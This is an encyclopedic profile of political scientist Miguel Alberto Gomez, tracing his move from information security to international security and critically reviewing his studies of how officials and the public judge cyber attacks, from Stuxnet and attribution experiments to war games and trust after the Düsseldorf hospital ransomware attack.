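# Miguel Alberto Gomez: career and research on cyber conflict

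## Education and career: Manila, Barcelona, Zurich and Singapore

Miguel Alberto Gomez is a Filipino political scientist who studies how officials and the public judge cyber attacks and new technologies. He worked in information security for eight years before retraining in international security and taking research posts in Zurich and Singapore.

### Computer science and a first paper on states

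Gomez earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at De La Salle University in Manila and then worked in information security for eight years, according to the biography published with his interview in E-International Relations, an online publication on world politics. The biography does not include dates for the degree or the industry work, or the names of any employers.

Gomez's university affiliation gives a rough date for his degree. The index entry for his November 2013 conference paper, *Identifying cyber strategies vis-a-vis cyber power*, lists him in De La Salle's Computer Technology Department. He must have graduated by about 2005 if he left industry before joining the department, but could have graduated somewhat later if the two jobs overlapped.

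He wrote the paper for the World Cyberspace Cooperation Summit in Palo Alto, California. De La Salle's research repository dates its publication to 26 February 2015, so it can appear under either year. Gomez compared the cyber power of states with the record of past cyber conflicts between them to identify strategies that states may use against each other. The paper's index keywords include clustering and partitioning algorithms, which sort cases into groups by similarity. These tools come from computer science, but his question was already about international politics. He hoped the answers would help governments deter attacks and limit the harm from them.

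### Why he changed field

Gomez has explained the move twice, some years apart. One explanation is on the alumni page of the Institut Barcelona d'Estudis Internacionals (IBEI), where he was in the class of 2015 of the master's programme in International Security. He says he had long wanted to understand relations between states from a security perspective, and thought the degree would show him the side of cybersecurity that his technical training had left out. He also wanted an academic career, and credits the programme with the skills he needed to move from computer science into security studies. He advises later students with the same ambition to take as much training in research methods as they can. He seems to have followed this advice himself, since he and a co-author later ran the pilot for their first experiments on cyber threats at IBEI.

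In the E-International Relations interview, which he gave after moving to Singapore, Gomez gives a political reason for the career change. China and several Southeast Asian states, including the Philippines, have competing claims to the islands and waters of the South China Sea. Gomez noticed that cyber operations seemed to go "hand in hand" with his own country's dispute with China, and he says this helped motivate both the career change and his later thinking. The two explanations are compatible, but neither the IBEI answers nor the abstract of the 2013 paper mentions the dispute, so the evidence for its role is his later recollection.

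In the interview, Gomez also describes a second shift in focus, from states to individuals, around 2016. By then it was clear that governments were using cyberspace as an instrument of statecraft, but scholars had said very little about how individual decision-makers and the public thought about it. He attributes this gap to existing theories' assumption of rationality. He found that assumption problematic because technologies are "ultimately just tools", and how people use them and whether they bring any strategic benefit depend on how the users and their intended targets see them. He accepts that the defence establishment and the international system influence what states do, but argues that an explanation without the individual is incomplete, especially when a technology adds a great deal of uncertainty to the decision.

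His years in industry have influenced how he talks about the profession. He tells younger scholars that insisting on a divide between practitioners and theorists is counterproductive, and that they should not pick a technology to study just because it is fashionable. He considers it more sustainable to ask how a technology interacts with what scholars already understand about international politics.

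### Teaching at De La Salle, and the 2016 study

After Barcelona, Gomez returned to the Philippines and taught the fundamentals of international relations. He does not name the university on the IBEI page, but it was probably De La Salle University. The author note in his article *Arming Cyberspace*, published in the Spring 2016 issue of *Global Security and Intelligence Studies*, describes him as an Assistant Professorial Lecturer there.

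Gomez probably also taught at De La Salle before his master's. He was affiliated with a department there in 2013, though departments can list people who do no teaching. The East-West Center, a research and exchange institution that hosted him at a seminar during his Zurich years, provides some support. In a biography for its *Securing a Digital Nation*, the center describes him as a former lecturer at De La Salle and the College of St. Benilde, also in the Philippines, but gives no dates. The 2016 author note lists him as a lecturer at De La Salle without naming a department, so the department he taught in after Barcelona is unconfirmed, as are the length of each period at De La Salle and his years at St. Benilde.

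*Arming Cyberspace* reflects Gomez's thinking at about the time he says it changed. In it, he asks why some states militarise cyberspace, meaning their armed forces adopt it for attack or defence, while others do not. United Nations researchers had counted 114 states with cyber programmes as of 2013, only 47 of which involved the military.

Scholars had offered two explanations, and Gomez thought neither sufficient. The first was that governments see an existential threat because their societies depend on networked technology, so they turn to the military. Yet no attack on critical infrastructure had been catastrophic, and Estonia had contained the large disruption of its banks and government services in 2007 without lasting economic damage. The second was that cyber operations offer an advantage because they are supposedly cheap, deniable and easier to mount than to stop. But they rarely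 achieved much. Stuxnet, the malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, did not hold back Iran's enrichment programme in the long run.

Gomez proposed combining the two. Strategic need gives a state its reason to militarise, and political elites raise the necessary resources by invoking the risks of dependence on technology. He therefore hypothesised that militarisation would rise with each of five factors: offensive operations by rival states, conventional "hard" power, society's use of information technology, technological risk, and the influence of what elites say.

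Nobody had measured militarisation across states, so he built a score:

*militarisation = 0.4d + 0.3s + 0.3u*

Here *d* stands for military doctrine, *s* for a national cybersecurity strategy and *u* for a unit responsible for cyberspace, and each takes the value 0, 0.5 or 1. A state would score 0.7 (0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15) if it had a dedicated military cyber doctrine (1), a national strategy that does not recognise state-backed attacks as a threat (0.5) and a civilian rather than a military unit (0.5). There was no guidance in the literature on exact weights. Gomez made them nearly equal and gave doctrine slightly more because earlier researchers had singled it out as important.

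He measured rivalry as the share of all recorded operations against a state that came from its rivals. For risk he borrowed a formula that private companies use:

*risk = (threat × vulnerability × probability × impact) ÷ countermeasures*

Gomez used malware infection rates on Microsoft systems and levels of internet use as proxies for the terms in the numerator, and a cybersecurity index from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, as a proxy for the denominator. The data had 88 observations, covering 2011 to 2014. He analysed them first with a Bayesian causal network, which maps likely cause-and-effect links between variables, and then with cluster analysis, to see whether states fell into distinct groups as those links would predict.

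The measures are rough, and Gomez acknowledges several of the problems. Governments do not publicise every attack, so open sources undercount them. His data on rivalries ended in 2001 and his data on national power in 2007, several years before the period he studied. He also counted every attack without a known source as coming from a non-rival, which probably understates the role of rivalry.

The choice most relevant to his later career was how he measured perception. Fear is very important to the argument, but the model represents it only indirectly, as the ratio of elite to non-elite statements on policy change in GDELT, an automated database of world news. That ratio cannot show whether an official or a voter is actually afraid, or why. Finding out would require asking people directly, which he began doing in Zurich.

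### Zurich and the doctorate

Gomez moved back to Europe for a full-time research position at the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. The center combines academic research with policy consultancy and trains junior researchers, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zürich*. It suited Gomez, who had a practitioner's background and wanted to do academic work.

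No biography gives the date he started in Zurich. He was still at De La Salle for the Spring 2016 article, and he was a Senior Researcher in Zurich by June 2018, when the journal *Politics and Governance* published *Fear, Uncertainty, and Dread*, his article with Eula Bianca Villar on how individuals judge cyber threats. Villar was a doctoral candidate in business and technology in Barcelona. They had submitted the manuscript in November 2017, so he may well have been in Zurich by then.

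He kept up his ties to Philippine policy from Switzerland. At the East-West Center seminar, he discussed what the Philippines could learn from American efforts to secure cyberspace. His panel included the chief of staff and cybersecurity adviser of the Philippine Senate and two officers of the Philippine Institute of Cybersecurity Professionals.

Gomez worked on his doctorate while employed in Zurich, but sources differ on where he was enrolled. The author note to the 2018 article describes him as a doctoral candidate at Cardiff University's School of Law and Politics. On the undated IBEI page, he writes that he is pursuing an "external PhD" with the University of Hildesheim in Germany, meaning a doctorate alongside employment elsewhere. He completed his doctorate in political science at Hildesheim, which E-International Relations, the East-West Center and his present employer all name as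 the university. The simplest explanation is that he registered at Cardiff first and later moved to Hildesheim, but none of these biographies mentions Cardiff, and Gomez has given no public reason for a change.

The date of the degree is also uncertain. He was a doctoral candidate in June 2018, and the East-West Center later introduced him as Dr. Gomez while he was still in Zurich, so he finished the doctorate in between. The biographies don't include the year, the thesis title or the supervisor's name.

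### Singapore

Gomez wrote in a post that he arrived in Singapore in December 2023, so his Zurich appointment would have ended that month or shortly before. He became a Senior Research Fellow at the Centre on Asia and Globalisation, part of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy at the National University of Singapore.

The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's staff page, *Miguel Alberto GOMEZ*, still listed him in the post in December 2025, which is the last official confirmation. AcademicJobs' *NUS Regional Resilience Grant*, a page on a recruitment site, gave him the same title in June 2026, but its wording follows his older biographies so closely that it may be copied from them. He is probably still there in late 2026, though neither page confirms it.

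Gomez now describes his research more broadly than he once did. In 2018 he described it as political psychology and its implications for the coercive use of cyber power. In Singapore he describes it as the study of how novel technologies in general shape policy, strategy and public opinion. The move to Singapore also suits his interest in places that cyber research has tended to neglect. When E-International Relations asked him where the most exciting work was happening, he named the study of thought and emotion in cyber conflict and research on regions outside North America and Europe. He values the regional work partly because it shows how middle powers, states with real resources that still cannot match those of the United States or China, approach cyberspace.

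### Four terms used in his research

A cyber operation is a deliberate action through computer networks to disrupt, spy on or damage an adversary's systems. People judging one often know little about it and may rely on a heuristic, a mental shortcut that ignores some of the available information. Someone who hears that hackers have broken into a country's banks, for example, might conclude that its power stations are equally exposed, without asking whether the two use the same systems. Gomez and Villar follow the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer in holding that a heuristic can work as well as slower reasoning, or better, if it suits the situation. Motivated reasoning, by contrast, means fitting evidence to what one already believes or wants to believe, as when a person who distrusts computers treats every reported breach as proof of catastrophe. To study such judgements, Gomez often uses vignette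 survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of a short scenario and then answer the same questions. One group might read about an attack that cut off the electricity and another about an ordinary day. Because chance decides who reads which version, the researcher can attribute a large enough difference in the groups' answers to the scenario rather than to the people in each group.

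## Experiments on how individuals judge cyber threats

Gomez's early work in Zurich starts from the observation that people fear cyber operations more than their results warrant. Gomez and Villar cite research by the political scientists Ryan Maness and Brandon Valeriano, who compile records of cyber conflict between states. Fewer than 5% of the recorded operations had changed the target's behaviour as the attacker intended. People continued to talk of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" even though only five of 68 states with cybersecurity programmes had shown they could inflict serious damage.

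Gomez used heuristics to explain both why governments under cyberattack so rarely give in and why people keep expecting disaster.

### Why governments resist: the Stuxnet case

Coercion means using or threatening force to change an adversary's behaviour. Scholars usually explain its success or failure with expected utility theory. According to this theory, a government multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. It gives in when complying has a higher total than resisting.

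In *When Less Is More*, a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Gomez (2018) argues that governments facing cyber operations rarely have the information for this calculation. He borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between a "small world", where the decision-maker knows every possible outcome and its probability, and a "large world", where the probabilities are unknown. Gomez uses a word processor as an example. Security professionals can estimate how many flaws a standalone program contains from their experience with similar software. The estimate is much less useful once users connect their word processors to work together, because nobody knows the state of all the other machines.

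Elaborate methods can do badly in a large world because a model with many adjustable parts may fit the accidental details of past cases and then predict the next case poorly. A heuristic avoids some of this error by ignoring detail. Gomez cites a study in which investors' portfolios of companies whose names people recognised did at least 10% better than other strategies. The shortcut worked because media coverage was correlated with market performance. Psychologists call this fit between a heuristic and its setting ecological rationality.

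Gomez thinks that cyber coercion suits heuristics in which a person decides using a single clue that separates the options. Serious attacks are rare, so there are few cases to learn from, and a clue that predicts one government's response may be useless for another. But the attacks usually happen between established rivals, whose earlier disputes offer some guidance. He chooses "Take The Last", in which the decision-maker first tries the clue that settled the most recent similar problem and, if it doesn't help, tries the clue that settled the problem before that.

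He applies the idea to Stuxnet, which damaged more than 1,000 centrifuges but did not make Iran give up enrichment. The usual explanation, which fits expected utility, is that Iran's losses were no greater than normal wear and tear, so resisting did it little harm. Gomez objects that Iran's leaders probably could not have known this. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 after being asked to investigate unexplained reboots in Iran, and he thinks the need for outside help suggests that the Iranians had not anticipated such an attack. He also thinks that a government confident in its defences would have retaliated more strongly or publicly accused its attackers.

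The Take The Last heuristic needs much less information. Between 2006 and 2010, the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran six times, the United States considered air strikes and Israel threatened military action. Iran resisted throughout. Whichever episode its leaders remembered, the heuristic would have led them to resist again.

Stuxnet is a weak test because all the earlier episodes ended in resistance, so it cannot be used to distinguish Take The Last from any other reason for Iran to stick to its policy. Iran's leaders may have valued the nuclear programme so highly that no plausible amount of damage would have changed their minds, which would be consistent with expected utility. Gomez had no first-hand accounts of the decision and calls the case a "plausibility probe", a check on whether an idea deserves further study.

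His other example has a similar gap. BoxingRumble, an operation against Chinese cyber espionage, did little damage, yet the Chinese operations stopped for a time. That is hard to explain if the amount of damage decides the outcome, but Gomez does not show which heuristic would have led China to stop.

He limits his claim in two ways. First, governments know a good deal about the effects of routine disruptive attacks, so expected utility may work well for those attacks. Second, organisations make the decisions in a crisis, so one person's reasoning cannot fully explain them.

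Gomez gave a rather different account a few months later in *Coercion and Cyberspace*, a September 2018 paper for the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano. He sorts cyber operations by purpose into disruption, espionage and degradative operations, which aim to damage or destroy the target's systems. He considers degradative operations best suited to coercion, provided that the harm spreads through the system, grows as it spreads and persists. Stuxnet met all three conditions. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, limited Iran's production of nuclear material and hid itself by sending operators false readings.

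Gomez attributes the failure of such operations mainly to the difficulty of making a threat work:

- The victim may not know who is attacking or which policy it is supposed to change.
- The attacker may threaten something the victim does not value much. A government mainly interested in controlling online content may not give in to threats against its banks.
- An attacker who demonstrates a cyber weapon to prove its resolve helps the victim prepare a defence.
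- Spying and sabotage use similar tools, so a government that complies and then finds an intruder in its networks cannot tell whether the coercion has ended.

Psychology has a smaller part in this account. Gomez mentions that leaders may misread a threat because they interpret it through a schema, a stored set of beliefs about a kind of situation. He adds that people tend to give losses more weight than gains, which can make them resist even when complying would do them less harm. These tendencies don't rule out Take The Last, but they could explain Iran's resistance without it.

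### Power plants and dread

Experiments offered a more direct way to study how people reach decisions than historical cases, which could not show this. Gomez and Villar ran two experiments for *Fear, Uncertainty, and Dread*. They define dread as apprehension about the negative consequences of an event. They expected people with little experience of cyber operations to rely on heuristics. They also expected people without domain expertise (knowledge of how computer systems and networks work, from training or practice) to choose unsuitable heuristics and feel more dread as a result.

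The participants were university students recruited through Prolific, an online platform for finding research subjects. They first answered questions about how much they trusted cyberspace. Each then took the role of an appointed official in an imaginary country and read one of four versions of a scenario, in which cyber operations had hit power plants in that country, in another country, in both or in neither (a 2×2 design). They then rated how threatening cyberspace was on a 10-point scale, where 5 was neutral.

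In the scenario, the two countries used cyberspace in nearly identical ways, but Gomez and Villar deliberately left out what technology each country's power plants ran on. A participant with domain expertise should realise that the plants might have different systems, so an attack abroad would not necessarily mean danger at home. A participant without it might assume that similar countries are equally exposed. That shortcut is ecologically rational only if the systems are alike.

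The first experiment used students from outside computing, and the second used students of computer science and related subjects.

| | Non-experts | Computing students |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 202 | 166 |
| Removed over attention problems | 56 | 54 |
| Analysed | 120 | 112 |
| Distrusted cyberspace beforehand | 66% | 51% |
| Average threat rating | 5.5 | 5.71 |
| Effect of a foreign attack | +1.34 points | Not significant at 0.05 |
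| Effect of a domestic attack | +1.13 points | Not significant at 0.05 |

Gomez and Villar drew random samples from the 146 non-experts who passed the attention checks to get four groups of 30, or 120 people in total. The group that read about neither attack gave an average rating of 4.2, compared with 5.7 for those who read only about the foreign attack and 6.7 for those who read about both. Non-experts who already distrusted cyberspace gave ratings 1.27 points higher than those who trusted it.

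Gomez and Villar infer that the non-experts used the representativeness heuristic, judging a case by its resemblance to another. They also suspect motivated reasoning, because among participants who read only about the foreign attack, the distrustful gave ratings 2.2 points higher. Among those who read about both attacks, the gap was only 0.8 points and could easily be due to chance. Gomez and Villar suggest that these participants had a recent foreign example in mind and did not need to rely on their older attitudes, which is possible but was not tested in the experiment.

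A more basic problem with calling the ratings a mistake is that news of an attack on a similar country is relevant information, and a sensible person might well become more worried on reading it. Gomez and Villar acknowledge that no one has established an "appropriate" level of dread, so they had no correct answer to compare the ratings with. They also say that the average rating of 5.5 is not elevated, and if the scale ran from 1 to 10, it was exactly the midpoint.

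Gomez and Villar's interpretation of the domestic attack result is also doubtful. They suggest that the group that read only about an attack at home saw the situation as routine, since its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the group that read about neither attack. But the overall average and the other three group averages imply that the domestic-attack group's average rating was about 5.4, close to the foreign-attack group's 5.7. With 30 people in each group, such a small difference is poor evidence that participants thought about the two attacks differently.

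### Did expertise make the difference?

Among the computing students, neither of the attacks had a statistically significant effect at the 0.05 level, nor did prior trust. The printed test statistic and p-value for the foreign attack do not match, so the exact strength of its effect is unclear. Gomez and Villar conclude that the students held a steady view of cyberspace, and that this supports their hypothesis about domain expertise.

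The evidence for that conclusion is weak. They analysed the two experiments separately and never tested whether the effects differed between the groups. One sample can give a significant result and another a non-significant one even when the true effects are similar. They had also planned their sample size to detect a fairly large effect, so they could have missed a smaller one among 112 people. On the article's standardised scale, the estimated effect of a domestic attack was about half as large for the computing students, which is some sign of a difference, but the effect was not zero.

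The average ratings do not support the hypothesis either. If a lack of expertise raises dread, the non-experts should have given higher ratings, but the computing students' average was slightly higher. The samples also differed in ways other than subject of study. About half of the recruits to the first experiment were women, compared with 22% in the second, and fewer of the computing students distrusted cyberspace to begin with.

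These students were experts only in a loose sense, since few of them would have handled an attack by a foreign state. Gomez and Villar partly recognise this, noting that computing courses grew out of efforts to stop hackers and criminals and may not prepare students for the politics of operations by governments. They call the second experiment inconclusive and say it cannot rule out motivated reasoning among the students.

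They also concede that the design does not identify any specific heuristic and only allows them to infer from the ratings that participants used one. They limit their findings to these samples and ask for replications before anyone generalises. The first hypothesis has a further weakness because all four groups received little information, leaving no well-informed group to show whether uncertainty led people to use heuristics.

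The last part of the article discusses organisations, which probably reflects the influence of Villar, who had researched how people organise in extreme environments. Overestimating a threat may lead officials to build capabilities they don't need or to provoke a rival, and underestimating it may leave their country exposed. Gomez and Villar suggest that organisations can reduce these errors by encouraging staff to aim for accuracy rather than defend what they already believe. They also propose experiments in which members of the same organisation discuss a threat together. Their own participants decided alone and answered to nobody, which is unlike most government work and, as they note, may have encouraged motivated reasoning.

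### Whom to blame

In two 2019 articles, Gomez moved from studying how threatening people find cyberspace to studying whom they blame for an attack. The second question is a better test of bias because its answer can be wrong.

For *Sound the alarm! Updating beliefs and degradative cyber operations* (2019), Gomez again recruited participants through Prolific, as stand-ins for political elites, who are hard to enlist. He registered the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to change the hypotheses after seeing the results. The scenario was loosely based on the dispute between China and its Southeast Asian neighbours that had helped draw him to the subject.

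As he explains in a blog post of the same title, participants received two facts: how often states are behind cyber operations in general, and how accurate investigators are when they identify a culprit. They then estimated the probability that a suspected country was responsible. The correct way to combine the two facts is Bayes' rule. If *b* is the share of operations that come from states and *a* is the investigators' accuracy, then

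*probability of guilt = (b × a) ÷ [(b × a) + (1 − b) × (1 − a)]*

Gomez's benchmark was 14.3%. The calculation gives this figure if, for example, 4% of operations come from states (*b*) and investigators are right 80% of the time (*a*). Out of 1,000 operations, 40 would come from states, and investigators would correctly identify 32 of them. They would also wrongly blame states for 192 of the other 960, so only 32 of their 224 accusations, or 14.3%, would be right. Someone who forgot how rare state operations are would answer 80%. Gomez adds that a perfect reasoner would answer below 14.3%, because the share in *b* was for states in general and not the particular suspect.

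He found that participants could use the information, but how well they combined it depended on the country's history and the order of the facts. They were more likely to overestimate a country's guilt if it had a history of belligerence, even when other information pointed the other way. When the investigators' accuracy came first, participants gave estimates noticeably higher than the general rate of state operations, which is an example of what psychologists call a primacy effect.

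The effect of order is the clearer sign of bias, since the same two facts should lead to the same answer in either order. Bayes' rule also gives an estimate above the general rate, so such an estimate is not a mistake in itself. The effect of reputation is harder to judge, because a belligerent record may be a good reason to suspect a country. Gomez had argued in his Stuxnet paper that rivals' past behaviour is a useful guide when other information is scarce. Relying on that record is a bias only when people give it too much weight.

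His other article that year, *Past behavior and future judgements* (Gomez 2019), used survey experiments to study how existing beliefs affect the attribution of degradative operations. He reports "seizing and freezing", a pattern named by the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster. People who want a definite answer seize on early information that provides one, then freeze and resist changing their minds. For instance, an official might blame a familiar rival within hours of an attack and later dismiss forensic evidence against another country.

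The primacy effect in *Sound the alarm!* looks like seizing, but Gomez did not explicitly test for freezing there. The difference matters for policy because better evidence can correct a hasty accusation if officials only seize, but may arrive too late to change anything if they also freeze. Gomez recommends training analysts, giving them better tools for weighing evidence, and sharing information between organisations so that people with different beliefs examine the same incident.

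### A stronger claim in 2020

Gomez revisited this research in *Bias and misperception in cyberspace*, published by Real Instituto Elcano in March 2020. In 2018 he had stressed how little information decision-makers have, but he now argued that they have plenty and that much of it is ambiguous. Investigators may find malicious code in a network without being able to tell whether the intruder wants to spy or to prepare an attack. More forensic data may not settle the question, and people may keep relying on their beliefs about a rival to answer it. His example is the cyber operation against the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics, which observers at first assumed had come from North Korea. A third party could exploit this habit by imitating the rival people already suspect.

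He also drew on wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider studied at the United States Naval War College. Participants hesitated to authorise cyber operations before fighting began, and treated them as comparable to nuclear weapons in their potential for escalation. These findings are useful support for the idea of dread because they come from a different method and concern decisions to use force.

In two places, though, Gomez claims more than his experiments can support. He writes that participants consistently blamed a known adversary "irrespective of available information", but he wrote in his summary of *Sound the alarm!* that they used the information and weighed it badly. He also writes that domain expertise appears to bring decisions closer to rational choice, and recommends more of it for political elites. The wider psychological research he cites gives good grounds for this, but his 2018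 experiments with Villar left the question open.

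## Officials, the public and cyber attacks: work with Whyte and Shandler

The participants in Gomez's early experiments were volunteers rather than officials, and each judged an imaginary attack alone. He and Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University later ran war games in which teams had to respond to an attack together. Gomez also worked with Ryan Shandler, a specialist in political psychology and cyber conflict, to survey the public after a real attack.

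### Why countries respond differently

In *Overcoming Uncertainty in Cyberspace* (2021), Gomez explains why states with similar technology and adversaries adopt different cyber strategies. Building on his earlier point that leaders' information is ambiguous rather than scarce, he argues that leaders interpret it using schemas drawn from their country's strategic culture, meaning its long-standing ideas about threats and the use of force.

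*Bias and misperception in cyberspace*, Gomez's 2020 paper for the Elcano Royal Institute, outlines how a schema works. Some feature of a new incident matches a schema that officials formed in earlier crises, often ones with no cyber element. Officials then use that schema to fill in whatever the evidence lacks, including the attacker's intent, and to arrive at a familiar response. This lets them act quickly, but they may carry over assumptions that do not hold in cyberspace.

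Gomez and Whyte (2020), in *Cyber Wargaming*, give an example from February 1998, when intruders spent three weeks copying data from unclassified US Department of Defense networks. The attacks seemed to come from several countries, including Israel, France and the United Arab Emirates. The United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, and officials at first assumed that Iraq was responsible. The intruders turned out to be teenagers in the United States and Israel.

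Theories of strategic culture can easily become circular, because a culture inferred from a country's behaviour cannot then explain that behaviour. Gomez tries to avoid this by arguing that ideas come first and that a strategic culture changes when the policies it leads to fail. He also accepts that one country can have several strategic cultures, and therefore several schemas. This is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to test. Almost any response will fit some schema unless the researcher specifies in advance which one an attack should activate.

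### War games in three countries

The war games were similar to the group experiments that Gomez and Villar had proposed in 2018. Gomez and Whyte first ran a large survey experiment with members of the public in the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). They wanted to know whether people become more willing to escalate when they are close to an attack's effects or have to respond urgently. They then built a matching war game with the Institute for National Defense and Security Research in Taiwan.

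In the game, cyber operations hit the media and critical infrastructure. Each team included a policy expert, a military expert and a cybersecurity expert. Players received different information depending on their roles and could keep it from their teammates, as officials from rival agencies might.

Players relied heavily on their existing beliefs. One team gave in to the adversary's demands because its members placed great value on human life. Gomez and Whyte consider that concern valid but think it kept the team from seeing that other adversaries might take the concession as a sign of weakness.

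In 2016, Whyte had used beliefs to explain the opposite outcome, arguing that liberal-democratic values led the United States to resist North Korean coercion. Both explanations may be right. But if values can explain both giving in and resisting, researchers need to record what players believe before the game starts. Otherwise, they can explain any decision afterwards by choosing a belief that fits it.

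The players who knew less about cyberspace turned to teammates who knew more. When that did not help, they based their assumptions on past incidents and their own fields. Gomez and Whyte warn that relying on experts can give one person or agency too much influence, so that policy serves narrow interests. This warning qualifies Gomez's usual advice that governments need more domain expertise.

They also ran games with participants from the United States and the Philippines. The clearest national difference was in how players decided whether a state was to blame. Americans compared the situation to a government's responsibility for dealing with a terrorist group within its borders. Players from Taiwan and the Philippines looked beyond the locations given in the technical evidence.

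Gomez treats this as a sign that players were applying solutions from other kinds of conflict. The American comparison fits that reading well. It is less clear that strategic culture explains the contrast, since Taiwan and the Philippines are both in disputes with China, and their players may have been thinking of a particular rival rather than following a national tradition. However, a different method offers some support: survey experiments by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen in the United States, Russia and Israel also found that preferred responses varied by country.

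### What a war game can show

Researchers can rarely observe officials in a real cyber crisis, because such crises are uncommon and the records are usually secret. A war game can serve as a substitute, as long as the players take the story seriously. To show that people can do this, Gomez and Whyte cite an experiment in which students read about George Washington's career. Those who read a suspenseful version took longer to confirm that he had become the first president, even though they all knew it.

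A believable scenario can still mislead if its designers exaggerate the threat or leave out something important. The Taiwan game had no political dispute outside cyberspace, which made it easier to isolate reactions to the cyber operations. But real operations usually grow out of existing rivalries, so experienced officials might have found the scenario unconvincing and behaved differently.

Giving players more freedom involves a similar trade-off. Jensen and Valeriano tightly controlled a separate series of games about a territorial dispute, varying whether the crisis began with a cyber operation and whether players could respond with one. In the early results, cyber operations did not make escalation more likely, and players who had a cyber option escalated less than those without one. The design allowed a direct comparison between conditions, but Gomez and Whyte object that it treated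 each group as a single decision-maker and did not examine how its members reached agreement. Their own game let them watch that process but made it harder to tell which feature of the scenario had caused a decision.

Other specialists have raised doubts about cyber war games in general. The Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021) says the games share common faults because cyberspace is unstable and knowledge of cyber weapons is split between different groups. These conditions make it hard to write a sound scenario, collect usable data and ensure that all the players understand what is happening. This matters especially in a game that deliberately gives its players different information, since a team may decide badly because of bias or because its members misunderstood each other.

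### Personal threat and "cyber doom"

Whyte and Gomez also studied the public. According to Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, where he works, Whyte often writes against "cyber doom", the belief that cyber attacks will cause a catastrophe. In their article *Breaking the Myth of Cyber Doom*, he and Gomez found that people's sensitivity to digital threats against the state depends on how threatened they feel personally.

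Gomez explained in his interview with E-International Relations that researchers usually measure personal threat in terms of physical safety, economic security or values, and that the most important of these varies from person to person. Someone who earns a living online may worry most about disruption, while someone who values the internet for free speech may worry more about censorship.

Gomez doubts that growing dependence on cyberspace must lead to more serious cyber conflict, because societies do not all invest in the technology to the same degree. He had earlier expected, in *Arming Cyberspace*, that militarisation would rise with a society's use of information technology. He also says that personal threat is only a starting point for measuring danger to a state. A population can feel safe while its government's networks are badly exposed, or the reverse.

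### Trust after the Düsseldorf attack

Shandler was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford when he and Gomez published their first joint research. Georgia Tech's *Ryan Shandler* page now lists him as an assistant professor in its School of Cybersecurity and Privacy. The two used a real incident in their research. On the night of 9 September 2020, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, spread through Düsseldorf University Hospital and disabled 30 servers. The hospital transferred a 78-year-old patient who needed emergency surgery to Wuppertal, about 30 km away, and the patient died soon afterwards. The attackers handed over the decryption key and disappeared after police told them they had hit a hospital.

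Between 30 September and 6 October, Shandler and Gomez surveyed 707 residents of the surrounding state, North Rhine-Westphalia. They asked respondents to pick the real event from a list that included invented ones, such as a fire at the city library. About 58% correctly chose the cyber attack. The researchers then matched people who knew about it with similar people who did not, which left 595 respondents for the main analysis.

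Foreign attacks often unite people behind their government for a time. Shandler and Gomez expected anger to have this effect and dread to have the opposite effect. They measured dread with the scale Gomez and Villar developed in 2018, and asked how confident respondents were that the government and security agencies could prevent future cyber attacks. Respondents gave all their answers on six-point scales.

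| | Anger | Dread |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the emotion among people who knew of the attack | +0.493 | +0.163 |
| Change in confidence for each extra point of the emotion | +0.135 | −0.370 |
| Resulting change in confidence | +0.067 | −0.061 |

People who knew about the attack had 0.2 points less confidence overall, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.37. Anxiety, which Shandler and Gomez describe as a vaguer and more temporary unease than dread, made no significant difference.

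Their figures do not support their conclusion that confidence fell because dread outweighed anger. A one-point rise in dread affected confidence more than a one-point rise in anger, but knowing about the attack raised anger three times as much as dread, so the two effects almost exactly cancel out. Nearly all of the 0.2-point difference in confidence must have come from something else, such as a judgement that the authorities had failed to protect a hospital.

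Shandler and Gomez made larger claims for a general audience in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Conflict and the Erosion of Trust*. They described a "sharp and enduring" loss of trust. In their survey, 83% of respondents reported some reduction in trust, and 32% reported an almost total loss of confidence. But they surveyed people only once, after the attack, so they could not observe anyone's trust falling or measure how long any loss lasted. The 83% figure is also hard to reconcile with the 58% who knew the attack had happened.

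### Distance from the attack

In *Trust at Risk* (2024), which also reports on 707 German respondents, Gomez and Shandler found that political trust after the Düsseldorf cyber attack was highest among people close to it and lowest among those far away. This differs from bombings, where people who live nearby usually suffer the strongest psychological effects.

They suggest that people near the hospital could see how limited the effects were, while people further away had to imagine them. Gomez said in the interview that films and television series such as *Die Hard 4* and *Mr. Robot* influence what people imagine.

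The explanation is plausible, but the two researchers have described the damage differently. In their first analysis they wrote that the hospital had to stop operating for many weeks, but in their Council on Foreign Relations article they wrote that it resumed regular services after a few days. If the closure lasted for weeks, local people would have had less reason to see the effects as limited. Residents of Düsseldorf may also have trusted the government more before the attack, which a single survey cannot rule out. The longest distance was 476 km, too far for anyone living in North Rhine-Westphalia, so at least one postcode was probably wrong.

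Randomised experiments avoid some of these problems. In *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti used this method with 607 people in the United States, 594 in Britain and 627 in Israel. They wrote that the idea that cyber attacks undermine trust in government was still untested, and their title suggests a more cautious view than Shandler and Gomez had taken.

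### Before and after an attack in Israel

Gomez's next study with Shandler included the earlier measurement that the Düsseldorf survey lacked. They worked with Gal Dor and Daphna Canetti of the University of Haifa, where Canetti is a professor of political psychology. Shandler, Dor and Canetti had already argued in *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* (2022) that such attacks can lead people to lose trust, demand military action and support giving up civil liberties.

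For *Fear over facts* (2024), Dor, Shandler and colleagues surveyed the same people immediately before and after a cyber attack on an Israeli hospital. People who had already considered cyber attacks threatening felt significantly more threatened afterwards, while those who had thought them harmless became more convinced that they were harmless.

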